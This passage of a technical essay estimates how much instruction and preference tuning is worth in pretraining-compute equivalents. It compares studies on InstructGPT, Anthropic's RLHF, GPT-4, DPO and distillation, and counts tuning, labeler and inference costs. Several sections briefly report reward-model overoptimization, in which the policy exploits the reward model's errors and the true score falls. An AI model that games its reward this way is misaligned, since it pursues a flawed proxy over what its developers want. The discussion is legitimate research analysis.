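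Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models forget less when they learn something new. That probably helps, but InstructGPT's alignment tax appeared at 175 billion parameters, in a model over three times as large as Anthropic's largest. The recipes also differed in several ways. OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while Anthropic's went up to 52 billion. Anthropic also skipped SFT on written demonstrations and used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a long prompt were present. Skipping SFT may matter, because on few-shot HellaSwag the 175B GPT-3 lost 5 points in SFT and regained some of them in PPO. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

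### Large models that gain less from the same reward

Two other studies found that larger models gain less. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6B reward model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the gold model. They compared 1.2B and 6B policies (the models that reinforcement learning adjusts), both of which had already been through SFT. The 6B policy scored higher overall, but its gold score rose less between the start of training and its peak.

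The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence from their starting points. The gap between the score from the small reward model and the gold score was also nearly the same, so the larger policy didn't exploit the reward model's errors more than the smaller one did. It seems to have had less to gain. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment tested just two sizes and used a model in place of human judges, and Gao and colleagues call for tests at more sizes.

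*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of sizes, from 9 to 200 billion parameters. With a 32B reward model, the average gain over SFT on MATH, LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions) fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest.

The multiplier can stay the same even when the gain shrinks, because scores often rise more slowly with compute near the top of a benchmark. If ten times the compute adds 10 points at every model size, the CEG of this stage falls from 2.8 to 1.5 for the largest model. If it adds only 4.3 points for that model, the CEG stays at 2.8. Hou and colleagues report the larger models' gains but not their scores, so we don't know how many points ten times the compute would add.

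Some of a small model's larger gain in preference tests may come from style. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length could therefore lower the multiplier more for a small model than for a large one.

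### What may reconcile the results on size

The studies that disagree about size also measured different things.

| Study | Sizes | Measure | Did the tuning aim at it? | Gain at larger sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (FLAN) | 422M to 137B | Held-out tasks | No | Changes from a loss to a gain |
| Bai and colleagues | Up to 52B | Public benchmarks, zero-shot | No | Changes from a loss to a gain |
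| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B and 6B | Gold reward | Yes | Smaller |
| Hou and colleagues | 9B to 200B | Mathematics, programming, science | Mostly | Smaller |

Small models start lower on tests of what the tuning aims at, so they have more room to improve. On other tests, the main risk is that tuning damages existing abilities, and small models seem to suffer more of this damage. If so, a small model's multiplier based on customers' preferences will tend to overstate what the same tuning does for a larger model, while one based on unrelated benchmarks will tend to understate it.

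This reading of four studies with different recipes is tentative, and some results don't fit it. The Flan Collection succeeded with small models, and the gain from Anthropic's RLHF on TruthfulQA increased with model size, although the crowd workers had been choosing the more helpful and honest answers. Even if the pattern holds, it gives only the direction of the change, so it can't replace a measurement at the size in question.

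The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares a much more capable model before and after tuning. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. If ten times the compute would have added 10 percentage points, the CEG is 1.07.

The results for single exams varied far more:

| Exam | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% | +11.6 |
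| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5.0 |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% | −5.2 |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% | −6.3 |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% | −6.8 |

These exams are short, so chance could explain the difference in chemistry scores. The percentages fit 31 and 38 correct answers out of 60, which differ by about 1.3 standard errors. Depending on the exam chosen, the same slope of 10 points could give a CEG of 14 or 0.2. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its way of sampling answers probably favored a model that follows instructions. That was sensible for measuring ability, but it removed the questions on which tuning was most likely to help.

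### Splitting a multiplier between SFT and RLHF

A published multiplier usually covers a whole recipe, but a developer may want to know what one stage is worth. If untuned scores rise with compute, a stage's multiplier is the compute an untuned model needs to match the model after that stage, divided by the compute it needs to match the model before it. The multipliers for successive stages combine exactly, because they all come from the same untuned curve. The factors behind the product of 3,900 for InstructGPT do not, because they came from different models and baselines.

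InstructGPT's few-shot benchmark scores at 175B allow the split. The RLHF stage here is PPO-ptx.

| Benchmark | CEG of SFT | Further factor from RLHF | Whole recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.23 | about 10 | 2.4 |
| QuAC | about 24 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| DROP | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 |

SFT lowered performance on HellaSwag and RLHF more than made up for it, while the reverse happened on QuAC. The multiplier of 24 is uncertain because it comes from extending a fairly flat curve beyond the largest GPT-3, and the SFT gain on DROP could be chance. Still, the stages clearly affect different tests differently, so no single factor for what RLHF adds to SFT would be right for all of these benchmarks. PPO without the pretraining text adds a factor of only 1.7 on HellaSwag, so most of the factor of 10 depends on including that text.

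More recently, Hou and colleagues tuned the open model GLM4-9B with SFT. They then applied PPO with either a 9B or a 32B reward model, sampling four responses to each prompt.

| Benchmark | SFT | PPO, 9B reward model | PPO, 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| GPQA | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |

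PPO improved performance in mathematics, science and programming but slightly lowered scores on MMLU, which depends heavily on knowledge from pretraining. Most of these gains shouldn't be credited to preference tuning, because the reward model was trained on both people's preferences between responses and labels that marked solutions to mathematics and programming problems as right or wrong. The experiment can't separate their effects.

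AlignBench is a better indication of the preference part. It tests general chat, and Hou and colleagues removed its mathematics and Chinese reasoning questions. On this test, the 9B reward model worked better than the 32B one, and sampling 16 responses per prompt instead of fewer made the result significantly worse. They suspect that the larger reward model learned more of the noise in people's preferences. If so, a larger reward model raises the multiplier for problems with definite answers but not for open-ended requests.

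Some other parts of the recipe made little difference. With the 32B reward model, PPO averaged 53.5 on the five benchmarks, and a variant called GRPO averaged 53.6. PPO also averaged 53.6 with 16 responses per prompt instead of four. The researchers collected over 200,000 training prompts, but most of the benchmark improvement came early in training. The reward continued to rise, so a multiplier calculated from it would have kept growing after the benchmark scores had nearly stopped improving.

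### The same stage after a stronger teacher

The credit a stage deserves also depends on how well the developers carried out the stage before it. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) showed this for tuning in which a language model replaces the human judges. A common recipe at the time used GPT-3.5's answers for SFT and GPT-4's preferences for the feedback stage. Because the stronger model entered only at the second stage, any benefit from it looked like a benefit of feedback.

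The researchers took about 46,000 prompts from conversations that users had shared online. They tuned several open base models in three ways:

1. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%.
3. SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Feedback improved on the first method for every base model, often by more than 10 percentage points, though by much less for Llama 7B. But SFT on GPT-4's answers did at least as well as the feedback recipe in every case. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The same was true when Anthropic's Claude supplied both.

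If feedback raises a model's win rate from 60% to 70%, the model gains 77 rating points. That is a CEG of 11 if ten times the compute adds 74 points, or 3.3 if it adds 147. With demonstrations from a better teacher in the first stage, the same feedback would have a CEG of about 1. A multiplier for feedback should therefore be reported with a description of the first-stage demonstrations.

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which feedback can only strengthen answers that appear in the preference data. If a weak language model writes those answers, even the best of them may be worse than a typical answer from a strong teacher, which SFT lets the language model being trained imitate directly. This explanation is incomplete, because in the experiments one answer in each pair came from the teacher.

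The base model mattered too. Training Llama 7B on preferences between answers sampled from Mistral 7B changed its win rate only from 45.0% to 47.6%. Training Mistral on preferences between Llama's answers changed its win rate from 71.1% to 68.5%. Most of the gap between the two models therefore came from the base model, although both have about 7 billion parameters. A multiplier published for one model may not apply to another of the same size.

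Sharma and colleagues caution against extending their result to human feedback. People find it easier to recognize a detailed, well-informed answer than to write one, so the demonstrations they write may be worse than the answers they would prefer. Language models have less of this difficulty. The result casts doubt on multipliers for AI feedback from that period, but it is no reason to reject InstructGPT's gain from RLHF.

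### Reward data and the stopping point

The reward model sets a limit on how far preference tuning can go. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score during reinforcement learning follows

R = d × (α − β × log d),

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises, reaches a peak and then falls as the policy exploits the reward model's errors. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is β × d. A larger reward model lowers β while leaving α almost unchanged. With α at 1, for example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79, or by 32%. If rating points rise in proportion, a stage with a CEG of 100 would then have one of about 430.

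More preference data also helps, but slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models of Gao and colleagues did hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes that performance rises roughly with

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the training allows. When data are the limit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the gain by about 12%. That would turn a CEG of 100 into about 170. When K is the limit, more comparisons add nothing. The formula fitted experiments in which a 70B reward model stood in for people, so its constants may not hold for human labelers.

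The choice of stopping point can outweigh both effects. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories, using other Qwen3 models as judges. On existing stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with a fixed 32B reference model more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the reference model gave higher ratings to the policies trained with verdict-only judges.

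The rating of a 4B policy trained with a trained 4B reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. With an untrained reasoning judge, the policy was rated 542 at that step, so training the judge looks helpful at the peak but harmful by the end. On the usual rating scale, the 302-point drop would divide the CEG by more than 100, even with the steeper slope of 147. The reference model learned from Reddit votes rather than direct human comparisons, and a limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Even so, any estimate from preference tuning should specify when training stopped and who chose that point.

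### When the untuned scores don't rise with compute

All these comparisons become harder when the base models come from several families. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a high but repeatable score, one that only 2% of tuned models exceed. They fitted the curve

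q = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bz))), with b ≥ 0,

where z is the logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score and L is the range above it.

Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, while the best tuned scores rose much more steadily with compute. Tuning added most on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and on the hardest level of MATH. It added much less on MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MUSR (multi-step reasoning). This pattern held across the range of pretraining compute, so the type of test predicted the gain from tuning more consistently than model size did.

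The usual rule for lower bounds fails when a base model scores lower than one with less compute. Suppose an untuned model scores 40% with 10²² operations, one from another family scores 37% with 10²³, and tuning raises the smaller model to 41%. The rule gives a CEG above 10, even though the smaller model was ahead before tuning. A safer comparison uses models from one family with similar pretraining data. If that isn't possible, the tuned model should at least beat the best untuned model with the same compute or less.

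The contrast between base and tuned models is partly due to the method. The fitted curve can't fall, because b can't be negative, whereas the base scores come from individual models and can. Some evidence for a real rise doesn't depend on this constraint. Curves fitted to one period missed their intended coverage in the next by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute.

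Picking the best tuned version of each model also makes tuning look better, especially for small models. The dataset contains 633 tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, but for Llama 3 70B it has only 26 from the first period and fewer than ten from any later period. If the versions of each model varied randomly around the same average, the best of 633 would be about 3.1 standard deviations above it and the best of a few dozen only about 2. Zhang and colleagues use a high percentile instead of the maximum partly for this reason, but they also report the gain from each base model to its best tuned version. An estimate of how that gain varies with size should compare equal numbers of tuned versions for each model.

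Where the tuned curve rises, it can be used to estimate a different multiplier, the factor by which a better recipe reduces the pretraining compute needed for a given score. This multiplier compares two recipes, so it doesn't require a base curve, but it also doesn't measure the value of tuning over no tuning. It does require a reliable slope, and even a tuned curve may be too flat to use. When Zhang and colleagues fitted scores against the number of parameters, they found that size had zero effect on MMLU-Pro scores at the start of the period.

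The date can matter a great deal on the hardest MATH problems. The high score for a 13B model rose from 3% to 94% over the period, while the estimated effect of size tripled. That improvement equals about a 3,600-fold increase in parameters when converted with the later slope, and more than a 10 billion-fold increase with the earlier one. Neither figure is an estimate of what instruction and preference tuning contributed, because the improvement also includes better pretraining and, in some models, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. IFEval is a better guide to that contribution, but a developer would still need base and tuned scores from one model family, with the checkable-answer stage left out.

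## Counting the cost of tuning

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures the benefit of tuning but doesn't count the compute used for tuning. For InstructGPT, tuning took little compute. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the 175B SFT model and 60 for the 175B PPO-ptx model, or 0.13% and 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

The compute figures for the SFT and PPO-ptx models shouldn't be added together, because the PPO-ptx model didn't start from that SFT model. OpenAI trained the SFT model for 16 passes over the demonstrations, but trained the starting model for PPO-ptx for only two, which would take less than 1 petaflop/s-day.

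If tuning uses a fraction f of the pretraining compute, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) after accounting for tuning is CEG/(1 + f). When f is 1.6%, the CEG of 2.2 on HellaSwag falls to 2.16. Such a small amount of tuning compute hardly affects the multiplier, although other costs can.

### Why one estimate is 0.31% and the other 1.6%

Davidson and colleagues put the cost of InstructGPT's tuning at 0.31% of pretraining, a fifth of OpenAI's figure. They counted tokens:

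1. In SFT, 13,000 demonstrations × 16 passes × 2,048 tokens is 426 million tokens, or 0.14% of GPT-3's 300 billion.
2. In reinforcement learning, 256,000 responses × 2,048 tokens is 524 million tokens, or 0.17%.
3. The sum is 0.31%. They found the cost of training the reward model negligible.

The figure for the first step agrees with OpenAI's 0.13%. Both figures seem to be based on every demonstration filling the model's 2,048-token window. The average demonstration, including its prompt, had about 450 tokens. At that length, the step would take 1.1 petaflop/s-days instead of 4.9.

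The estimate in the second step is too low for PPO-ptx, which also trains on eight pretraining examples for every response. Writing and scoring the responses also takes compute. The next table estimates each part, using 6N operations per token for training and 2N for running a model. The value model is a second 6B network that predicts the reward, so that PPO can compare the reward each response gets with the reward expected.

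| Part of the 175B PPO-ptx run | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the responses | 6.4 | 0.17% |
| Training on pretraining text | 51.0 | 1.40% |
| Writing the responses | 2.1 | 0.06% |
| Scoring them with the SFT model, for the KL penalty | 2.1 | 0.06% |
| Running the reward model and training the value model | 0.3 | 0.01% |
| Total | 61.9 | 1.70% |

The total is within about 3% of OpenAI's figure of 60. The agreement is partly luck, since most responses and their prompts were shorter than 2,048 tokens. But halving their length would only lower the total to about 56, so the pretraining text explains most of the gap on any reasonable assumption.

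Without the pretraining text, PPO would have used about 11 petaflop/s-days, or 0.3% of pretraining compute. The text barely changed labelers' preferences, so OpenAI could have had nearly all of the preference gain with that 0.3%. Most of the remaining compute went to protecting other abilities. About 0.3% is therefore the right figure to use with a preference multiplier for plain PPO, and 1.6% should be used with the benchmark multipliers for PPO-ptx.

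Tuning takes more compute relative to pretraining for small models, because OpenAI used 6B reward and value models at every size. For the 1.3B model, the same calculation gives about 1 petaflop/s-day for tuning, including up to 0.25 for training the reward model. That is nearly 4% of the 27.5 petaflop/s-days that pretraining took.

The reward model also began as a pretrained 6B GPT-3, which took about 125 petaflop/s-days to train. If all of that compute were added to the 1.3B model's total, GPT-3 would have used only 24 times as much compute as the small model, instead of over 130 times. OpenAI already had the 6B model, so counting all of its compute toward one small model overstates that model's share, but a developer starting from nothing would have to include it.

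### Instruction tuning, preference tuning and reasoning

Instruction tuning on public data can take more compute than tuning on demonstrations. OpenAI tuned a copy of GPT-3 on 896,000 FLAN examples. If every example filled the context window, this took 22 petaflop/s-days, which is 0.6% of the pretraining compute and over four times the compute for the demonstration-tuned SFT model, which labelers preferred. The reward model's scores for the FLAN copy stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more than half of the compute brought no visible improvement.

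Preference tuning has since become simpler. DPO doesn't need new responses during training (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Skipping that step would have saved little compute for InstructGPT, because generating responses took only about a fifth of the operations in PPO without the pretraining text.

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, generating responses takes most of the compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes experiments where the model could write up to 14,000 tokens per problem, and 64 of the 80 GPUs only generated responses. Runs to test individual design choices took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the largest runs took 30,000 to 100,000. The supervised stage before them used 32 billion tokens of reasoning traces, over 75 times as many tokens as InstructGPT's SFT. Both stages train reasoning, so neither belongs in the compute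 total for teaching a model to follow ordinary instructions.

Two reports list compute for supervised tuning and reinforcement learning separately, and they differ in which stage used more. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model tuned to search for information. Its supervised stage took about 240 GPU-hours and its reinforcement learning about 1,536, more than six times as many. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, report about 17,205 GPU-hours for supervised tuning of a 30-billion-parameter model and 763 for the released reinforcement-learning run.

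Neither project's reinforcement learning is a good guide to how much compute preference tuning uses. Glasseek used it for search, and Raj and colleagues rewarded results that a program can verify. Their supervised data covered reasoning as well as instructions, so those hours overstate the compute used for instruction tuning alone. Both teams started from another company's model, so expressing their compute as a percentage of pretraining would require that company's figures. GPU-hours also don't convert directly into operations, because chips differ in speed and rarely run at full capacity.

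### Failed runs, searches and evaluation

Reported figures for tuning usually cover only the run that produced the final model. Raj and colleagues say that theirs exclude discarded runs, retries and experiments that varied one part of the recipe. OpenAI tried five learning rates for the 175B SFT model. If each trial was a full run, the search took 24.5 petaflop/s-days, five times the 4.9 reported for the model. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and training, including experimental runs, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they don't give a total.

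Evaluation can take more compute than training. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), experiments on a 0.6B model took 234 GPU-hours of training and 410 of evaluation. For a 4B model, training took 1,787 GPU-hours and evaluation took 723. These totals exclude crashed jobs and the supervised tuning that came first.

Research into tuning recipes can take far more compute than using one. The experiments in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) took over a million A100 GPU-hours, while a single reinforcement-learning run took at most five days on eight GPUs, or 960 GPU-hours. At half of an A100's peak speed, which is probably a generous assumption, a million hours is 5.6 × 10²³ operations, 1.8 times GPT-3's pretraining. A developer who copies a published recipe avoids most of this computation because someone else has already done it.

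### Paid labelers

Compute figures also omit the cost of paying people to write demonstrations and compare responses. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 per human preference sample, based on an earlier project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The estimate covers only the workers' pay, not recruitment, training or supervision.

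At that price, InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings would have cost $43,000. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-4 took $50 million and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts compute at $2.50 per 10¹⁸ operations. At that rate, the PPO-ptx run would cost $13,000 and GPT-3's pretraining $785,000. Adding the rankings raises the cost of tuning from 1.6% to about 7% of the cost of pretraining.

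This figure is rough. Compute was more expensive when OpenAI trained these models, which lowers the labelers' share. But ranking four to nine responses takes longer than comparing two, and the demonstrations also cost money.

Language models can now supply preference data much more cheaply than people can. Banerjee and colleagues had an 8B model write conversations and a 32B model choose between responses, which cost about one cent per sample for general helpfulness and two cents for summarization. They tuned three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT and DPO, using either human or synthetic data. With synthetic data, most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, and it never matched synthetic data on summarization. A language model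 judged the results, although it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

Spending a little on human data could even make a model worse. The untuned Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of comparisons with reference summaries. After tuning on 230 human samples, which cost $300, it won 20%, and it needed about 6,000 samples, or $7,800, to recover. If more pretraining improves these summaries, the $300 of tuning had a CEG below 1.

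### A larger model as teacher

The price of one or two cents covers running the 8B and 32B models but not training them. The omission is much larger when a small model learns from one of the most expensive models available. Davidson and colleagues discuss Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model tuned on about six million answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They estimate its CEG at about 10, because it roughly matched ChatGPT, which they think used about ten times as much training compute. (ChatGPT is itself a tuned model, so the comparison isn't with an untuned baseline.)

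The compute figures depend on how much of the teacher's compute they include. The second row below assumes 1,000 tokens per example and a teacher with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the sizes of these models.

| Cost | Operations | Compared with Orca's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning Orca | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 3% |
| Running the teacher to write the answers | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 3% |
| Training GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 250 times |

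Running the teacher roughly doubles the compute used for tuning, and including the compute used to train it, as in the third row, reverses the conclusion. With a CEG of 10, reaching Orca's performance through more pretraining would take 10 × 8 × 10²², or 8 × 10²³, operations. Training GPT-4 took 25 times that much. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4 only to teach Orca, training a larger model directly would have taken far less compute.

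In reality, a teacher has many other uses, and its training compute can be divided among many students. Orca's own pretraining, its tuning and the teacher's answers total 8.4 × 10²² operations. That leaves 7.2 × 10²³ of the 8 × 10²³ for a share of GPT-4's training, so 28 such students would cover all of it. Davidson and colleagues estimate ChatGPT's compute at 4 to 24 times Orca's, so the number of students could be between 11 and 85.

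A company that can already buy the teacher's answers should count the price of those answers and the cost of its own tuning. An estimate for a developer without access to such a model should include the cost of training the teacher. The method can't extend the frontier by itself because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, it requires a teacher better than the student.

### The saving in use

Tuning happens once, but a popular model may answer requests for months. At 2N operations per token, a 1.3B model needs 2.6 × 10⁹ operations and a 175B model needs 3.5 × 10¹¹, about 135 times as many. Using the small model instead of the large one therefore saves about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token. After about 250 million tokens, the savings equal the 1 petaflop/s-day used to tune the 1.3B model. After about 7 billion, they equal the compute used for its tuning and pretraining combined.

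The tuned model saves less compute if its answers are longer. PPO made answers on WebGPT 2.3 times as long. If the tuned model's answers were 2.3 times as long as the large model's, the compute needed to generate them would fall by a factor of 59 instead of 135.

A tuned model can also save compute at the same size, because it no longer needs solved examples in every prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimate that few-shot prompts make each request use between 5 and 50 times as much compute. If tuning the 175B model removes 500 tokens from each prompt (an invented figure), the saving matches the 60 petaflop/s-days used for tuning after about 30 million requests. The saving is smaller if the operator processes a fixed prompt once and stores the result.

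The 135-fold saving in compute applies only to tasks where the small tuned model does as well as the large one. The preference results suggest that it often did on the open-ended requests of OpenAI's customers. On the word-removal test by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-3 was right about 15 times as often as the 1.3B InstructGPT. The small model still uses about a ninth as much compute per correct answer on that test, but this doesn't help someone who needs an answer it gets wrong.

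Most services receive a mixture of requests. Suppose the small model can handle a share q of them, the operator can tell which ones in advance, and the large model handles the rest. Compared with using the large model for everything, the cost is

q/135 + (1 − q).

| Share the small model can handle | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| 57% | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 9.4 times |
| 99% | 58 times |

The 57% figure, used here only as an illustration, is the share of OpenAI's customer prompts that were open-ended writing or brainstorming. Even if the small model could handle 99% of requests, more than half of the remaining compute would go to the 1% that need the large model.

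Once a developer has the data and the reward model, tuning the 175B model takes only 1.6% as much compute as pretraining it, so few would offer customers the untuned version. Developers therefore need to know whether the small tuned model is good enough compared with the large tuned one, and a win over plain GPT-3 doesn't show this.
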